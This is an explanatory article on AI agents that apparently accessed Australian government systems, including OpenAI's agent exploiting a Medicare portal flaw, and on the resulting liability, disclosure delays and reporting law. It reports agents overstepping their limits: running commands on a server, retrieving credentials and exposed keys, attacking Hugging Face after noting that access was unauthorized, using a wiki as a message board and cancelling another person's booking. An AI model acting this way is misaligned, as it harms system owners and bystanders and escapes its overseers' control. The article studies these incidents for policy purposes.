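The guest endpoint probably explains how the agent reached the reporting tool without a password. It doesn't explain how the agent ran commands, because visitors are only supposed to choose options such as a time period and get a report. Novaknown had pointed out that a public entry point doesn't prove that every file behind it is public. Services Australia's security staff confirmed on September 15 that the portal had a vulnerability. The agent most likely entered through an open endpoint and then exploited a flaw behind it, which most security specialists would call a break-in.

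This reading relies largely on OpenAI's account. The company had little reason to exaggerate what its model did, but the agent's activity logs would be better evidence. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released them when The Record published its article, and the documents the government later tabled in parliament are emails and text messages. Without the logs, outsiders can't check how often the portal refused the agent or exactly how the agent got further.

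OpenAI's statements also conflict about whether the model accessed credentials. On September 10 the company said it had found no evidence of this, but on September 28 it said the model had retrieved some credentials. OpenAI may have found more evidence between the two statements.

### What the government's documents add

The tabled documents show the Australian government was also slow. Services Australia's security team found OpenAI's email during a daily inbox check, almost 36 hours after it arrived. Staff then spent several days confirming the flaw, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on September 22, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

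OpenAI had described the matter as a "security vulnerability", which may have contributed to the delay. The public uses the same inbox to report flaws, and staff first checked that this one was real. OpenAI was also reporting that its own model had already used the flaw.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a review of the government's response. The government released only the recommendations on November 10, but the review itself is now public. In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the department judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's notice inadequate, but called the company's later engagement constructive. It also found that the government had designed its incident procedures for malicious attacks, so officials didn't consider the wider policy questions early enough. PM&C considers the incident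 important more for the gaps it exposed in Australia's preparations than for its immediate effects.

### When a server allows more than its owner intended

Authorization in law usually means the owner's permission, which may differ from what the server's authorization check allows.

OpenAI's agents reached three other Australian systems in June, and in some of them the owner's permission is hard to determine:

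- The New South Wales crime statistics bureau has a public map that supplies every visitor's browser with credentials for its API. A model made requests through the map and received system settings and operational logs. The bureau meant visitors to use those credentials, but presumably not to read its logs.
- At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve report settings and survey totals. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this should have been accessible.
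- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents downloaded statistics that appear to have been public.

The law could let a caller do whatever the server allows. This rule would be easy to apply, and it would protect a researcher who opens a page that an agency published by mistake. But it would also make it lawful for one user to cancel another user's tennis booking whenever the server doesn't check who owns it.

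A rule based only on what the owner intended would protect Ana, but it would also let an owner publish a file, regret it, and accuse everyone who read it of trespassing. A compromise is to ask what a reasonable caller would have understood. Ben knows that booking 5107 isn't his. A visitor to the Medicare portal would understand that guests may request reports but may not run commands on the server.

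### Computer-misuse law in Australia and the United States

Australia's federal Criminal Code has two offences that might apply. Section 478.1 covers unauthorized access to restricted data, and section 477.2 covers unauthorized modification of data. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, an article by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, explains that prosecutors must prove, among other things, that a person intended to cause the access or modification.

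The Code defines restricted data as data protected by an access control system, so a defendant could argue that nothing available through the open guest endpoint was restricted. That argument is much weaker for the server's internal files, which the reporting tool was presumably meant to keep from visitors. Section 477.2 also covers changes to unrestricted data, but only if the person is at least reckless about whether the change will impair the data or the computer's operation, and adding a small test file may not impair either.

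In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or to exceed authorized access, and obtain information. The Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of exceeding authorized access in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had looked up a license plate for money in a database he was entitled to use for work. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because his improper purpose didn't change which records he could open. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but didn't decide whether contracts and policies count as gates or only technical barriers do.

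In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court considered a company that collected public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn had told it to stop. The court found that the Act probably doesn't prohibit collecting pages that anyone can see without a login. This reasoning would cover collecting most of the public statistics that OpenAI's agents gathered, but it gives little support for running commands on the server behind those pages.

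An older American case is closer to BOLA. In 2010, two men found that an AT&T server would return an iPad owner's email address to anyone who supplied that owner's SIM card number. They wrote a program to guess the numbers and collected about 114,000 addresses. A jury convicted one of them, Andrew Auernheimer. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state, so it did not rule on whether a missing check amounts to permission.

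### Intent when the agent acts alone

These laws assume that the person who caused the access intended it, as a thief who reads Ana's booking does. When an agent reads the booking unprompted, the person who started the agent may have meant only to reserve a sports court, and the agent isn't a person who can be convicted.

During the Hugging Face attack, one agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had authorized only the target server, but agents then attacked Hugging Face anyway. If an employee had written that, a prosecutor could use it as evidence that the employee knew the access was unauthorized. But the law ordinarily attributes knowledge to a company through its people, and no settled rule treats a model's text as its developer's state of mind.

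An operator may find it harder to claim ignorance after the first incident. Someone who keeps running agents without restrictions, knowing that they have broken into other systems, is arguably reckless, though recklessness won't be enough where an offence requires intent. Australia's Home Affairs Minister, Tony Burke, said companies should never be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded" (quoted from the Guardian in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026).

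A victim may be able to sue without proving intent, since a negligence claim depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care. But the loss usually has to be large enough to justify suing, and losing a place in a gym class is not. Sparke Helmore also notes that an individual suing over a serious invasion of privacy may be unable to get evidence of what the AI company did.

### Who should be responsible

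At least four parties could bear some responsibility when an agent exceeds its instructions.

| Party | Gym waitlist | Medicare portal | Reason to hold it responsible | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Bird | None apart from OpenAI | Sets the goal and benefits from the result | May not have foreseen what the agent would do |
| Operator | Bird | OpenAI | Chooses the agent's tools, limits and supervision | A private individual can't test a model thoroughly |
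| Model developer | Anthropic | OpenAI | Trains the model and can correct it for everyone | Can't see or control every use |
| API owner | The gym and its software supplier | Services Australia | Could have blocked the request | A missing check isn't an invitation |

The case against OpenAI is unusually clear because the company trained the model, chose the task, ran the agent and left out some of the usual safeguards. Services Australia's flaw made the access possible but does not excuse it, just as the public recovery phrase did not excuse the spending in the wallet case.

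Responsibility for the gym cancellation is more divided. Bird gave the agent access to his account, but he couldn't have known that the server would let it cancel other people's places. Anthropic is better able to reduce the agent's tendency to act this way, and the gym's software supplier could have prevented this cancellation with an ownership check. These parties can settle by contract who pays for what, but the stranger on the waitlist probably has a contract only with the gym. The most practical rule is therefore for the gym to restore that person's place first and recover any costs from the others later.

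### OpenAI's list of cases

Until September 2026, OpenAI mostly treated unauthorized behavior by its models as a research matter. It knew its agents had used the wiki as a message board but did not disclose this until outside researchers published a report. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the company said it had usually described such behavior in research publications, but had reported the Hugging Face break-in promptly because it was a security incident. It promised a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning model behavior that departs from what the developer or user intends.

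OpenAI then began to publish individual cases. Fortune counted 19 by October 16, most of them from May or June. The list lets other developers learn from incidents that might otherwise have stayed private, but it can't show how often agents misbehave, because the number of cases depends on how far OpenAI's review has got and what the company decides to publish. The review covers "billions" of training and evaluation runs, and OpenAI told The Record that it was prioritizing the most serious incidents and expected the work to take months.

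Most of the criticism concerns the delays. OpenAI notified the New South Wales crime bureau on September 18 and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on September 24, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026). OpenAI says it waited because it wanted to complete its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. The company apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary committee on October 6. At the same hearing, Anthropic said that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorized interactions with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

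Waiting for a full account reduces errors, and OpenAI's first email was apparently wrong or incomplete about credentials even after a month's work. But while OpenAI investigated, Services Australia didn't know its portal had a flaw that others could also find. A two-line warning in mid-August would have let the agency take the portal offline.

### Reporting deadlines in the European Union

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The code is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models can use it to show that they meet their reporting duty under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. A developer sends its first report to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

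| Type of serious incident | Deadline after the developer learns that its model was involved |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Staged reports suit cases like the Medicare one, because a developer can give a quick warning and correct the details later.

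If Australia had applied the five-day deadline to the Medicare incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by August 17, counting from the latest date on which its security team could have documented it. OpenAI took 24 days longer. The code might not have required any report, since the website was Australian, the model was unreleased and the known harm was small. Reports under the code go to the authorities, so the owner of the affected service needs a separate warning.

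A reporting deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident doesn't help if nobody is checking for incidents. OpenAI took almost two months to find the Medicare access, so the five-day period would have started only then. A reporting duty therefore works best alongside a duty to monitor agents.

### Australia's 18 recommendations

Albanese's government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on November 10. Recommendation 3 is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within set time limits, including cases where a model misbehaves without a cyberattack. Companies have no new duties yet, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set neither a reporting rule nor a start date. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027 and to create a regulator that can impose significant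 penalties.

Australia's existing reporting duties don't cover every incident involving an AI agent. Under the Privacy Act, an organization that suspects a serious breach of personal information must assess it and may have to notify the people affected. The Medicare agent apparently retrieved no personal information, so that duty probably didn't apply.

Recommendation 4 is to explore ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as protecting those who disclose them. Lawmakers would have to define a near miss carefully. The thirteen failed attack requests to Library and Archives Canada probably deserve a report, because they show what the agents would try. But if every refused request counted, officials would receive too many reports to read.

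Recommendation 8 asks officials to consider changing the criminal law. One option is a "failure to prevent" offence for a developer whose model behaves harmfully, if the developer "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Australia already has an offence of this kind for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that anyone at the developer intended a break-in, which would remove the main obstacle in the current law. The court would instead examine precautions such as network limits, monitoring and the response to earlier warnings. In late May, for instance, OpenAI's staff had seen some agents get forbidden internet access, though on different tasks.

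As worded, the offence would apply to developers, so it wouldn't cover Bird or a business that runs someone else's model carelessly. It's also unclear whether the offence would have covered the Medicare case. The Guardian reported that OpenAI will face no criminal penalties over the incident, and Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the incident would have breached the proposed laws. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are so wealthy that fines barely affect them.

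Criminal penalties could discourage the incident reports that the government also wants, since a company may hesitate to give the police detailed evidence against itself. The review compares its suggested protections to Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict how the government may use information that companies share about cyber incidents. Lawmakers could prevent a prompt report from being used against the company that files it, while still allowing prosecution based on other evidence. They could also make hiding an incident a more serious offence than failing to prevent it, so that a company that discovers a break-in by its own agent is always better off reporting it.
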